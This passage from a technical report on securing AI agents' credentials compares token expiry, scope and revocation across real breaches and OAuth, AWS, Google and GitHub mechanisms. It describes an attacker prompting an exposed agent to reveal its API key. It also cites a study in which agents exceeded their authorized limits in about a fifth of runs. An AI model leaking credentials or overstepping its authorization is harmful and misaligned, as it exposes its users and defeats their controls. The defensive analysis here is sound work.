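One-hour access tokens would not have kept the thieves out, because they also had refresh tokens and could renew their access. If they had taken only access tokens, a shorter lifetime would have forced them to return to Drift's systems for new ones between visits to Cloudflare. But the export was so quick that a token with five minutes left would have been enough.

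Narrower scope could have stopped the theft at Cloudflare, which used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. Drift probably needed permission to create support cases, and perhaps to look up contacts, but not to export the text of every old case. The published accounts do not say which permissions Drift requested or whether customers could refuse some of them. Restricting access to Drift's own network addresses might also have worked. Salesloft published a list of those addresses and told customers to treat any others as suspect. The attacker's addresses that Cloudflare recorded belonged to rented cloud servers and were on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses.

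Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but they would have had to do so before 17 August to protect Cloudflare. Cloudflare did not notice the logins on 12 August, presumably because an integration is supposed to log in by itself, and it learned on 23 August that it was a victim.

The revocation on 20 August also covered only some of the credentials Drift held. On 9 August, the thieves had used tokens for a different integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft could not revoke, so it asked those customers to revoke them in each service's settings. For the OAuth connections, Salesloft eventually replaced the keys that identify Drift to other services, which invalidated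 all the affected tokens.

The repair may also have put new tokens at risk. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Salesforce to Drift, which would have given Drift new tokens. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft said in August that it saw no continuing malicious activity, and nobody has reported a theft of the replacement tokens. But a new token adds little protection if an intruder can still read the system that holds it.

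Expiry would have helped most with the credentials inside the stolen records. Customers asking for help had pasted keys and logs into Cloudflare's support cases, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It found no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them more than a week after the theft. If they had expired after an hour, almost all would have been useless by the time the thieves copied them. A short lifetime can therefore limit how far a breach spreads even when it cannot prevent the first theft.

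### A model key that an agent revealed

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used it for three weeks. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, with a control page on the internet behind a Google login. The researcher had largely relied on AI to write the page's code, and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login. METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. After finding the page, the attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and it did. To prevent this kind of theft, Kasselman and colleagues require that a model have no access to credentials.

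The attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, but METR lost no money because the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. METR did not notice sooner because its evaluations routinely involve heavy usage and produce many spurious errors. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

METR does not give the key's age, but it hardly matters because the attacker took the key from a running server. He also added his own login key to the server, so he could have returned for each new API key as the old one expired. A one-hour lifetime would have forced him to do that, and he would have lost access at most an hour after METR shut the server down. At his average rate of use, an hour of access was worth about $1,200.

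The damage was smaller because of the stolen key's scope, which covered only publicly available models. METR keeps its credentials for unreleased models behind separate barriers that this researcher could not pass. A spending cap would have limited the damage further. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the lifetimes of its credentials and narrowed some permissions.

Other thieves appear to want access to AI models too. SecurityWeek reports that an incident at Braintrust, where companies store their keys for AI providers, affected at least one customer, and three more reported suspicious spikes in their AI use.

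### How the three remedies compare

| Breach | One-hour lifetime | Narrower scope | Prompt revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | Impractical for a public download | Would have protected all the private data | Possible when the scanner first found the link |
| Snowflake customers | Would have worked only if passwords expired too | Unclear from the published accounts | Would have stopped the use of logins known to be stolen |
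| Cloudflare, 2023 | Would have stopped the attacker, unless he had hurried | Would have prevented the remote-control tool | Would have kept him out |
| Salesloft's Drift | Would have failed, because the thieves had refresh tokens | Would probably have prevented the export at Cloudflare | Needed before 17 August, came on 20 August |
| METR's model key | Would have failed while the attacker could reach the server | Did protect unreleased models; a spending cap was unavailable | Would have worked, but METR did not notice for three weeks |

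Of these breaches, a short credential lifetime would clearly have stopped only the one at Cloudflare in 2023, where the attacker had old copies of credentials and no known way to renew them. It would also have stopped the Snowflake logins if it had applied to the passwords. In the two thefts that involved AI agents directly, at Salesloft and METR, the stolen credentials were live, and scope mattered more than lifetime. Two cases are far too few to show that thefts from agents are usually like this, but agents do tend to run on machines that receive new credentials all day.

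Prompt revocation looks good in almost every row of the table because we assumed that somebody knew what to revoke. In practice, Microsoft dismissed the warning, Cloudflare thought the credentials were unused, and METR mistook the thief's activity for its own. Each acted within days, and mostly within hours, of understanding what had happened.

### Breaches that nobody reports

Companies publish reports about stolen credentials that worked. When a thief finds an expired token, there is no breach to disclose, so a collection of breaches cannot show how often short lifetimes prevent one. It also cannot show what share of thefts involve old credentials, because cases like these get attention partly for the age of the credential or the size of the breach.

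Cloudflare reports that on 9 August, three days before the Drift thieves entered its Salesforce account, they used a secret scanner to test a Cloudflare customer's API token, but the request failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, and the token could have expired, been replaced or never worked. Cloudflare found the failed request only because it was reconstructing a theft that had succeeded by another route.

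Reports also omit facts that the test requires. Of the credentials described here, only Microsoft's storage link has a published date of first use and an expiry date. For the others, the reports give at most the time since the leak. The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and Salesloft has not explained how its breach began.

Services that issue tokens could supply some of the missing evidence. They already reject requests that carry expired tokens, and they could count how many of those requests come from addresses the token's owner has never used. Some would be harmless, such as those from an employee's laptop on a new network, but a large number would be direct evidence that expiry stops thieves.

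## Expiry and revocation

A credential expires at a time set by its issuer, unless somebody extends it. Expiry ends access even if nobody knows the credential has leaked. Revocation can end access much sooner, but only if a person or monitoring program sees a reason to order it and the order reaches the service that accepts the credential.

Expiry and revocation are separate protections, and a credential may have only one of them. An API key with no end date can be revoked but never expires. Many one-hour access tokens expire on time but cannot be revoked sooner. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* holds developers to one-hour tokens because the department could not end the session of a thief who stole an eight-hour token. Microsoft's leaked storage link effectively had neither protection, because somebody had extended its expiry to 2051 and Azure could not revoke that token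 individually.

### Why a service can miss a revocation

Suppose that at 10:00 a mail agent receives an access token that lets it read its user's mailbox until 11:00. At 10:10 the user withdraws the agent's access. How soon the agent loses access depends on how the mail service checks the token.

If the token is signed, the service can check it offline, using only the signature and the details in the token. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But nothing in the token changed at 10:10, so it still passes every check, and the agent can read mail for another 50 minutes.

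*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW, describes the same gap in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. An administrator who suspects an attack can disable a user's account and revoke the refresh tokens, but an access token the attacker already holds may keep working for up to 90 minutes.

If the token is an opaque reference, the service has to query the issuer to find out what the token allows. The issuer's response changes as soon as the user withdraws access, so the agent's next request fails.

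### Revocation and introspection in OAuth

OAuth has standard requests for revoking a token and for checking whether a token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the revocation request. A program sends the authorization server a token it no longer needs, along with its own login. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and then invalidates the token. The specification requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the server can revoke only refresh tokens, the mail agent can't renew its access at 11:00 but keeps its current access for the remaining 50 minutes.

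A success reply to a revocation request does not always mean that the token has stopped working. AuthHero, an open-source login server, reports success when asked to revoke an access token but does nothing, because it keeps no record of access tokens. The specification has an error code for servers that cannot revoke a given type of token. Software that revokes an agent's token after each task should therefore test whether the token still works.

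The program that holds the token makes this request, so it is little use to a security team that suspects the program. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that names a user instead of a token, so a security tool can end all of that user's access at once. Here too, the server must revoke refresh tokens but may leave access tokens active, and a success reply means only that revocation has begun.

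Chen and Su (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* that revoking an agent's token under the 2013 standard does not affect the tokens of sub-agents it created. They propose a request that specifies an agent and how many levels of its sub-agents to cut off with it. Their proposal and Parecki's are both drafts by individuals, and the security section of Chen and Su's is still blank.

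A service can check whether a token is valid through a request called introspection. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the service sends the token to the authorization server, which replies that it is active or inactive. The reply for an active token can also include the scope, the user and the expiry time. The server should not say why a token is inactive, so the service can't tell a revoked token from an expired one. The service must also prove its identity, since otherwise an attacker could use the server to test guessed tokens.

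Introspection can double the traffic, because every request to the mail service causes another to the issuer. According to Insinuator, Microsoft does not offer it in Entra ID because it considers the extra round trip impractical at its scale. If the issuer stops responding, the service must either refuse every request or accept tokens it has not checked.

Services can reduce both problems by storing each answer for a while, but Richer warns that this lets a revoked token keep working until the stored answer expires. If a service stores answers for five minutes, the mail agent could keep reading until 10:15.

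### Sending revocations to the services

The issuer can also notify services when something changes, so that they don't have to keep asking. The Shared Signals Framework, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one system sends signed security messages to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages about ongoing access. Its "session revoked" message identifies the session and can also name the user and the device. Other messages report a changed password, a new role or a device that no longer meets company rules. The profile covers "human or robotic users", which would include agents.

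The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both specifications as final in September 2025, along with a third for reporting compromised accounts, and named Apple, IBM and Okta as adopters. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) also lists Google. Tulshibagwale co-wrote CAEP and works for a company that sells products based on it.

A companion document that sets the minimum features different companies' products need to work together is unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group opened the review in July 2026 and agreed in September to make changes and start again. The OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025) show that special provisions for agents were still under discussion.

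### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft implements this idea as continuous access evaluation (CAE). When an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, Entra ID sends an event to services such as the mail service Exchange Online. If a program then presents an access token that has not expired, the service rejects it and returns an error called a claim challenge. The program must discard its stored token and return to Entra ID, which checks the user again. Older programs can't handle the challenge, so a program has to declare that it supports CAE when it requests a token.

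Microsoft aims for near real-time enforcement but says delays of up to 15 minutes are possible. Insinuator timed eight kinds of event on four services, three times each, by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint Online and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Three runs per case show that delays vary but are too few to establish a worst case.

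In every test, when a company allowed access only from certain network addresses, the service instantly refused requests from anywhere else. According to Microsoft, the service already holds a copy of the address rule and checks each request against it, so it needs no message from Entra ID to enforce the rule. The result is therefore weak evidence for Insinuator's conclusion that the connection between Entra ID and the services is sound. Microsoft says a change to such a rule can take up to a day to reach the services.

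The table applies these figures to the mail agent, assuming that it makes one request per second and that the withdrawal invalidates its refresh token. If the refresh token still worked, the agent could renew its access.

| How the service checks | Access after 10:10 | Requests the agent can still make |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 50 minutes | 3,000 |
| Introspection on every request | None | 0 |
| Introspection with answers stored for 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 300 |
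| Event, at SharePoint's usual speed | 10 to 40 seconds | 10 to 40 |
| Event, at Exchange's slower speed | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 300 |
| Event, at Microsoft's stated limit | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 900 |

The event rows also depend on Microsoft sending an event for the withdrawal. It sends events for changes such as deleting or disabling an account, resetting a password and revoking all of a user's refresh tokens, but not for a user withdrawing her consent from one application. To stop a mail agent quickly this way, an administrator would have to end all of the user's sessions or, if the agent had its own identity, disable that identity. According to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), CAE now covers some programs with their own identities, and disabling one can end its access to Microsoft 365 data within minutes.

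Few services support CAE. Of the 740 readable tokens Insinuator obtained for Microsoft's own services, 33 (4.5%) supported it. These included tokens for Azure DevOps, where a coding agent might keep its code, but not for Azure Key Vault or Azure Storage, where it might find secrets and data. Other companies' services currently have no direct way to support CAE.

### Are longer tokens safer if services receive events?

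Microsoft combines event-based revocation with longer-lived tokens. A token that supports Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) can last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". It argues that longer lifetimes make applications more stable without weakening security, because the company now relies on events instead of expiry to cut off access.

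The argument depends on how often an event arrives. Suppose access should end at a random point in a token's life. A one-hour token alone then has 30 minutes left on average, and a 28-hour token whose event never comes has 14 hours, or 840 minutes. If events succeed in a share p of cases and take one minute, the average remaining access with the longer token is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 840 minutes

This falls below 30 minutes only when p is above about 97%. Taking five minutes per event instead of one hardly changes the threshold.

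A company that disables a departing employee's account may meet that standard on the services CAE covers. It is very unlikely to meet it for theft, because somebody or something must notice the theft before there can be an event. Cloudflare and METR both took more than a week to learn of theirs. Unless the company has tied the refresh token to a device, a thief who steals it can also avoid CAE by asking for an ordinary access token, which events do not affect.

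Combining short-lived tokens with revocation events avoids most of this trade-off. Events can end access quickly, and expiry limits the damage if an event fails. In Insinuator's tests, only seven of the 33 services that supported CAE issued the extended tokens. Administrators can restore the normal lifetime for those tokens by setting how often users must sign in. The tokens then need renewing more often, so the reliability problem that led Microsoft to lengthen them remains.

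### Cutting off AWS credentials by issue time

Nobody can individually cancel the temporary credentials that come with an AWS role. But AWS checks the role's current permissions on every request, so an administrator can stop the credentials from working by changing those permissions.

The usual way to revoke AWS role credentials before they expire is a deny rule based on issue time. Suppose a thief copies a coding agent's credentials at 13:50 and the company finds out at 14:00. An administrator adds a rule to the agent's role, denying every action to credentials issued before 14:00. After the short delay it takes the rule to spread through AWS, the stolen credentials stop working, although they haven't expired. The agent's software requests new credentials, which work normally because they were issued later. The AWS console has a button that creates the rule.

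The rule stops every program that uses the role until that program gets new credentials, so giving each agent its own role limits the interruption to one agent. The rule does not help against a thief who can still read the agent's machine. It also does not affect long-lived keys, because they have no token issue time.

A thief may also have used the role to assume other roles, and credentials from those roles need their own deny rules. In the attack that Sysdig investigated, the thief moved through 19 identities, so stopping him this way would have required finding every role among them and adding a rule to each.

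### How refresh-token rotation detects a copy

Unlike these methods, refresh-token rotation can reveal that a thief has copied a token. Hardt's 2012 OAuth specification describes this rotation. Each time a program uses its refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one, invalidates the old one and records which token replaced which.

If a thief copies an agent's refresh token, R1, and uses it before the agent does, the thief receives an access token and a new refresh token, R2. When the agent later presents R1, the server detects that it has already replaced that token, so two parties must have held it. The server cannot determine which one is the thief, so it revokes R2, and the user has to approve the agent again. The same happens if the agent refreshes first and the thief then presents R1.

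The server detects the theft only when the second party tries to refresh. If the agent's access token lasts an hour, the thief may have most of an hour before the agent presents R1. Even after that, any access token he holds works until it expires if the service checks it offline. The bulk export at Cloudflare took under four minutes. If the agent no longer runs, only the thief refreshes, so the server never detects the theft and he can keep renewing for as long as it allows.

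Rotation can also raise false alarms. An agent that loses its network connection before R2 arrives may try R1 again, and if several copies of an agent share one refresh token, one of them will soon present an old token. Some servers allow for this by accepting the old token for a few seconds, but a thief can also use it during that time.

### Do short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary?

If tokens expire within minutes, a company might do without introspection, events and deny rules, and services can check tokens offline. Lodderstedt and colleagues list short-lived access tokens as an alternative to immediate revocation.

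But the argument covers only access tokens. Somebody must still be able to stop renewal by revoking the refresh token or disabling the agent's identity. Otherwise, the agent can keep its access indefinitely by renewing a five-minute token. This is why the 2013 standard requires support for revoking refresh tokens.

For access tokens, how much revocation adds to expiry depends on how quickly the revocation would take effect. A five-minute token has two and a half minutes left on average, about as long as Exchange Online often takes to respond to an event, so revocation would add little. A one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for an agent making one request per second to make 1,800 requests. If the user sees the agent deleting the wrong messages, she needs a way to stop it sooner. Shutting down the agent's software may not be enough if a sub-agent or a thief has a copy of the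 token.

Revocation may also be too slow against an agent that acts in seconds. Even if a monitoring program had revoked the token the moment the Cloudflare export began, the thieves would have finished if the revocation had needed five minutes to take effect. With the 10 to 40 seconds that SharePoint usually takes, they would have lost access partway through. Okta advertises sub-second delivery of revocations but gives no measurements. Even that speed would not stop a single request that deletes a database, which only a narrower scope or a check before the action can prevent.

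Checking for revocation on every request can be fast. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a test program that checks each agent request's signature, revocation status, holder and scope. It took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop. That figure covers only the check, and a real service would also need a current list of revoked tokens or a network connection to the program that has it. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells a related product, also found that three common toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, include no revocation by default, so developers have to add it.

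## Narrowing what a token can do

A narrow enough scope prevents a single destructive request that revocation would come too late to stop. Scope limits which actions a token allows, such as reading, writing or deleting, and which resources they apply to, such as one repository or folder. It can also set conditions that each request must meet, such as coming from a certain network address or staying under a spending cap.

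The permission names in Microsoft 365 roughly follow these axes. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a resource, an operation and an optional constraint, separated by dots. `User.Read` lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` lets it read the profiles of everyone in the organisation.

A token can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. A mail agent with read-only access to every mailbox in a company can't delete a message, but a thief who steals its token can copy all the mail.

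### Smaller roles and downscoped tokens

A company can remove permissions from an agent's role, which affects every credential issued from that role. Or it can leave the role unchanged and issue a credential that allows less than the role does, which is called downscoping.

Suppose the coding agent's tasks need ten storage buckets between them, but each task needs only one folder. Removing nine buckets from the role would break most of the tasks. The company could create a separate role for each folder, but it would have to maintain them all. With downscoping, one role can serve every task, and each task gets a token limited to the folder it needs.

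The drawback is that the role itself stays broad. If the agent's software requests the credentials, an attacker who controls that software can leave out the restriction and receive everything the role allows. Something outside the agent, usually a credential broker, therefore has to apply the restriction. Permissions that no task needs should still be removed from the role, because downscoping does not protect them from someone who can use the role directly.

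### An AWS session policy, step by step

A program takes on an AWS role by sending a request called AssumeRole, and it can attach a session policy to that request. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the resulting credentials allow only what the role and the session policy both allow:

session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

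Suppose the coding agent's role can list, read and write files in all ten buckets. Today's task needs only the sample invoices in the `discounts` folder of a bucket named `billing-tests`. The broker assumes the role with this session policy and passes the credentials to the agent:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
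      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::billing-tests/discounts/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::billing-tests",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "discounts/*"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement allows the agent to read files in the folder, and the second allows it to list them. The second statement needs a condition because listing is an action on the whole bucket, and without the condition the agent could see the name of every file there.

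| Request | Role | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in `discounts` | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| List the files in `discounts` | Allows | Allows | Succeeds |
| Write a file in `discounts` | Allows | Does not allow | Fails |
| Read another folder in `billing-tests` | Allows | Does not allow | Fails |
| Read any of the other nine buckets | Allows | Does not allow | Fails |
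| Delete a file in `discounts` | Does not allow | Does not allow | Fails |

The agent's session can perform two of the role's three actions, and only in one folder instead of ten buckets. If the broker mistakenly added an eleventh bucket to the session policy, the agent still could not open it, because the role does not allow it. A bucket can also have its own policy, and an explicit denial there overrides any permission in the role.

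AWS's *STS / Client / assume_role* gives these credentials a default lifetime of one hour, with a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of 12 hours. A company therefore can't use this request to get the five-minute lifetime that would stop many of the thieves who watch GitHub, but it can limit the credentials' access to a folder of sample invoices.

### Google Cloud's access boundaries

To downscope a token on Google Cloud, a broker first obtains an ordinary access token for a service account, which is an identity for a program. It then exchanges that token for one with a Credential Access Boundary, a list of rules. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, each rule specifies a bucket and the maximum permissions the holder can have there, and it can add a condition, such as a required prefix for file names. A boundary can contain up to ten rules, and each token can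 have only one boundary. Like a session policy, a boundary can remove permissions but not add them.

If the condition checks only file names, the agent can read every file in the folder but gets an error when it tries to list them, because a list request names the bucket instead of a file. Google's solution is a second check on the folder prefix in the request. A developer who doesn't know about this might conclude that the boundary is too strict and remove the condition, which would open the whole bucket to the agent.

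As of August 2026, access boundaries work only for Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, so a company can't use one to restrict a token for a database or a virtual machine. For other services, Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* recommends creating several service accounts with different roles, which means going back to smaller roles.

Google's servers can do the exchange, which takes a network request for every new token. In the newer method, which Google recommends, the broker fetches cryptographic material that lasts for a set time, such as an hour, and generates restricted tokens itself. That makes it practical to create a different token for each file an agent opens. But anyone who stole the material could presumably generate tokens too, up to the limits of the service account, so the material needs the same protection as a broad token.

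### GitHub's installation tokens

When the coding agent's company requests an installation token from GitHub, it can list up to 500 repositories and the permissions the token should have. GitHub won't grant access that the installation lacks. If the request names no repositories, the token covers all of the installation's repositories, as with Ellipsis's agents, and if it lists no permissions, the token gets all of the app's. A developer who forgets both settings gets the broadest possible token, and no error alerts her to the mistake because the token works.

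Neither setting can limit a token to a folder or a branch. A token that can write to the billing repository's code can write to all of it, so the company has to protect the main branch through the repository's own rules.

GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition, also rejects token requests that combine too many repositories and permissions. GitHub suggests requesting fewer of either, or installing the app on every repository in the organisation. Installing it everywhere simplifies the request but lets anyone with the app's private key obtain tokens for every repository.

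### Scopes and token exchange in OAuth

Each service defines its own OAuth scopes, so a program can't request narrower access than the service offers. Some services now offer scopes for single resources. Longo and colleagues describe a kind of Microsoft consent that lets someone who owns two Teams groups give an app access to only one.

A program can also use a token it already has to get a narrower one, through a 2020 standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693). The program sends the authorization server its current token, the name of the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs, and the server returns a new token. For example, an agent that manages a user's mail and calendar could get a calendar-only token for a sub-agent that books meetings. The server decides which permissions to grant, so the new token may not be narrower. The original token stays valid after the exchange,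 so the first agent must keep it away from the sub-agent.

Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, from 2023), replaces the scope name with a structured description that has a type and can include fields for actions, locations and a particular resource. One example in the standard authorizes a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. A mail service could use the same format to let an agent send one message to one address, but the service would have to define what the description contains, show it clearly to the user and check it on every request.

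Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose putting such limits into signed tokens that agents can pass to each other. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 trip budget, and the coordinator gives $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. A service that receives the flight agent's token checks that no grant in the chain is wider than the one before it. The check compares each grant only with its parent, so it would still pass if the coordinator gave two agents $4,000 each, or $8,000 in total. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

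| Mechanism | Narrowest action | Narrowest resource | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS session policy | Single operation | One file | Policy size |
| Google access boundary | Permissions in a role | Files whose names match a condition | Cloud Storage only |
| GitHub installation token | Read or write, by category | One repository | No limit by folder or branch |
| OAuth scope | Whatever the service offers | Often a whole mailbox or account | Services choose the scopes |
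| Rich authorization request | Whatever the service defines | Whatever the service defines | Services must build support |

### How much access goes unused

The largest recent measurement of excess permissions covers human workers. In its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, the access-control company Oso worked with the data security company Cyera to compare the permissions that 2.4 million workers had with those they used over 90 days. The workers used 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions, and 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data. An agent that works through an employee's account inherits all of that employee's access, and Oso argues that it will use permissions the employee never touched.

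The 4% figure partly reflects people who did nothing in the applications during those 90 days. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, workers who took some action used 17% of their permissions, which still leaves about five in six unused. Unused permissions aren't always unnecessary, since an administrator may restore a backup only once a year. Both companies also sell products for controlling access.

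At least one empirical study of how companies' permissions are used in practice came before Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), which calls itself the first. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed.

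Longo and colleagues collected more than 8,000 entries for third-party apps from Microsoft 365's stores and other sources, but could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They grouped these apps by purpose and looked for permissions that were unusual within each group. Many apps asked for access to a whole organisation's directory, files or chats without a clear reason, and some lacked permissions that their stated purpose required. Because the method compares apps with their peers, it can't detect a group in which every app asks for too much.

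The evidence for AI agents is weaker, and much of it comes from surveys. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. An Alliance survey published a month earlier found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, so many respondents may not know what their agents have done.

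### Can a task's needs be known in advance?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's permissions can be set for each task. Companies give people broad roles because nobody could set up new permissions for every task a person does. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions when the task is assigned.

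*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to narrow access when it hands work to sub-agents. One test task asked whether satellite images and legal documents justified a change to a boundary. For the image analysis, the untrained model gave a sub-agent a whole folder and tools for reading, searching and finding files. The trained model gave it three files and only the reading tool, and the sub-agents still completed the task. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it shows only that such precision is possible.

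Other models do worse. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises a benchmark in which leading models had to predict the permissions for a task before starting it. They omitted access that the task required and granted access that it did not need. Missing permissions stop the work, which gives developers a reason to grant broader access next time.

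#### Needs that appear halfway through

Some tasks can't be specified in advance. If a user tells a mail agent to do whatever her accountant asked for in the latest message, nobody knows which permissions the agent needs until it has read the message. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) calls this an indirection. Its system checks each call the agent makes against the user's task and asks the user for permission if the task did not determine the call.

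The coding agent has the same problem when it discovers that the discount rule is in a shared library. A strict limit can also make a task impossible, as *Permission Denied* (2026) found when it tested coding agents under security policies. Before judging any agent, the researchers replayed a known correct solution under the strictest policy. If that solution failed, they tried to write another that obeyed the policy. A company could do the same by replaying its agents' successful tasks from last month with narrower tokens and seeing which tasks fail.

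#### Tasks with more than one smallest grant

Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions that allow each operation, then looked for sets of permissions that allowed the whole task and could not be reduced. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, had at least two such sets, neither of which contained the other. For Google the share was 3.2%.

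For example, either of two scopes is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The first allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something, by Xu's count. The second is nominally read-only and allows 565 operations, of which 61 change something. A company worried about damage might choose the second, and one worried about leaks might choose the first.

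This example also shows that even the smallest scope can be broader than a task needs, since the task here is only to read some project details. Downscoping cannot produce an OAuth scope narrower than those Google has defined. The account behind the token may have fewer permissions than the scope allows, which would reduce the real exposure.

Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables, so the percentages do not show how often real agents face this choice. He also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient grants. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a grant that could not be reduced without becoming insufficient, but they chose the one allowing the fewest operations in only 74%. In a separate test, they chose the narrowest grant 80% of the time when the list included the number of operations each grant allowed, and 55% of the time when it did not. Authorization servers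 could show these counts to the people who approve requests.

#### Policies that are too long

An AWS session policy can contain at most 2,048 characters. The policy for the `discounts` folder takes about 270 without spaces, and each extra folder in the same bucket would add about 55, so around thirty folders would fit. But if a task needs fifty scattered files with addresses of 60 characters each, the list alone takes 3,000 characters. The developer can either name a whole folder, which allows more than the task needs, or split the task between two sets of credentials.

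AWS also compresses the session policy together with other session data, and the compressed result has a separate size limit. AWS warns that a developer may not be able to tell how close a request is to that limit before sending it. The broker therefore needs a plan for requests that exceed the limit. Retrying without the session policy would give the agent all the role's permissions.

### Asking for more access during the task

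If nobody can predict everything a task needs, the agent can start with a few permissions and request more when it gets stuck, which is called a step-up request. When the coding agent needs the shared library, its software requests read access to that one repository from the broker. A person or an automatic rule approves the request, and the broker issues a second token. The second token is read-only and the first does not change, so the agent still can't write to the library.

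An agent has to recognise when it needs more access. GitHub typically reports a private repository as "not found" when the token does not cover it, so the agent could wrongly conclude that the repository no longer exists.

Xu reports that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with few scopes and adding more as needed. A series of small requests might add up to more access than one well-planned request. Xu tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows, each within a single Google service. In about 99% of them, an agent that took the narrowest sufficient scope at every step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow. Xu did not test Microsoft's permissions, which overlap more.

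Per-call issuance goes further by creating a separate credential for each call. For a request to read one file, the agent would receive a token that can read only that file. On AWS the token would still last at least 15 minutes, but a thief could use it only to read the same file again.

Both methods take little time when a rule decides, but much more when a person does. If a task takes sixty calls and a person needs twenty seconds to consider each one, she would spend twenty minutes approving a task she delegated to save time. If the agent starts with access to the billing repository and asks only when it needs something else, she might see two or three requests. People who see many prompts also tend to stop reading them, so sixty approvals would probably protect her less than three.

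Software could answer some of these requests for her. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would grant a permission. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, and 66.9% of the time for users whose earlier choices it had not seen. At twenty confident predictions a day, it would get about one wrong. The study also found that users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

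A step-up request helps only if the agent cannot act without it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks that limited what the agents were authorized to do. The agents overstepped those limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Asking the user before finishing could help agents stay within the limits, but an agent might not ask. If the token does not cover an action, the service refuses it whether or not the agent asks.

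*Beyond OAuth* suggests reducing the number of prompts by having the agent look things up before it submits its task for authorization. The mail agent would first read the accountant's message with a read-only token, then make one request for exactly what the message requires. The user approves once, and the token that can change things is narrow. But the agent needs fairly wide read access during the first step, and read access was all the thieves needed to export Cloudflare's support cases.

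## Credentials created on demand by a broker

Downscoping and step-up requests both rely on a credential broker outside the agent. If the broker creates credentials just in time, an attacker can't steal them ahead of time because they don't exist yet. An agent can fetch a stored key at the last moment in much the same way, which keeps the key out of the agent's settings file, but the key exists before the task and still works afterwards.

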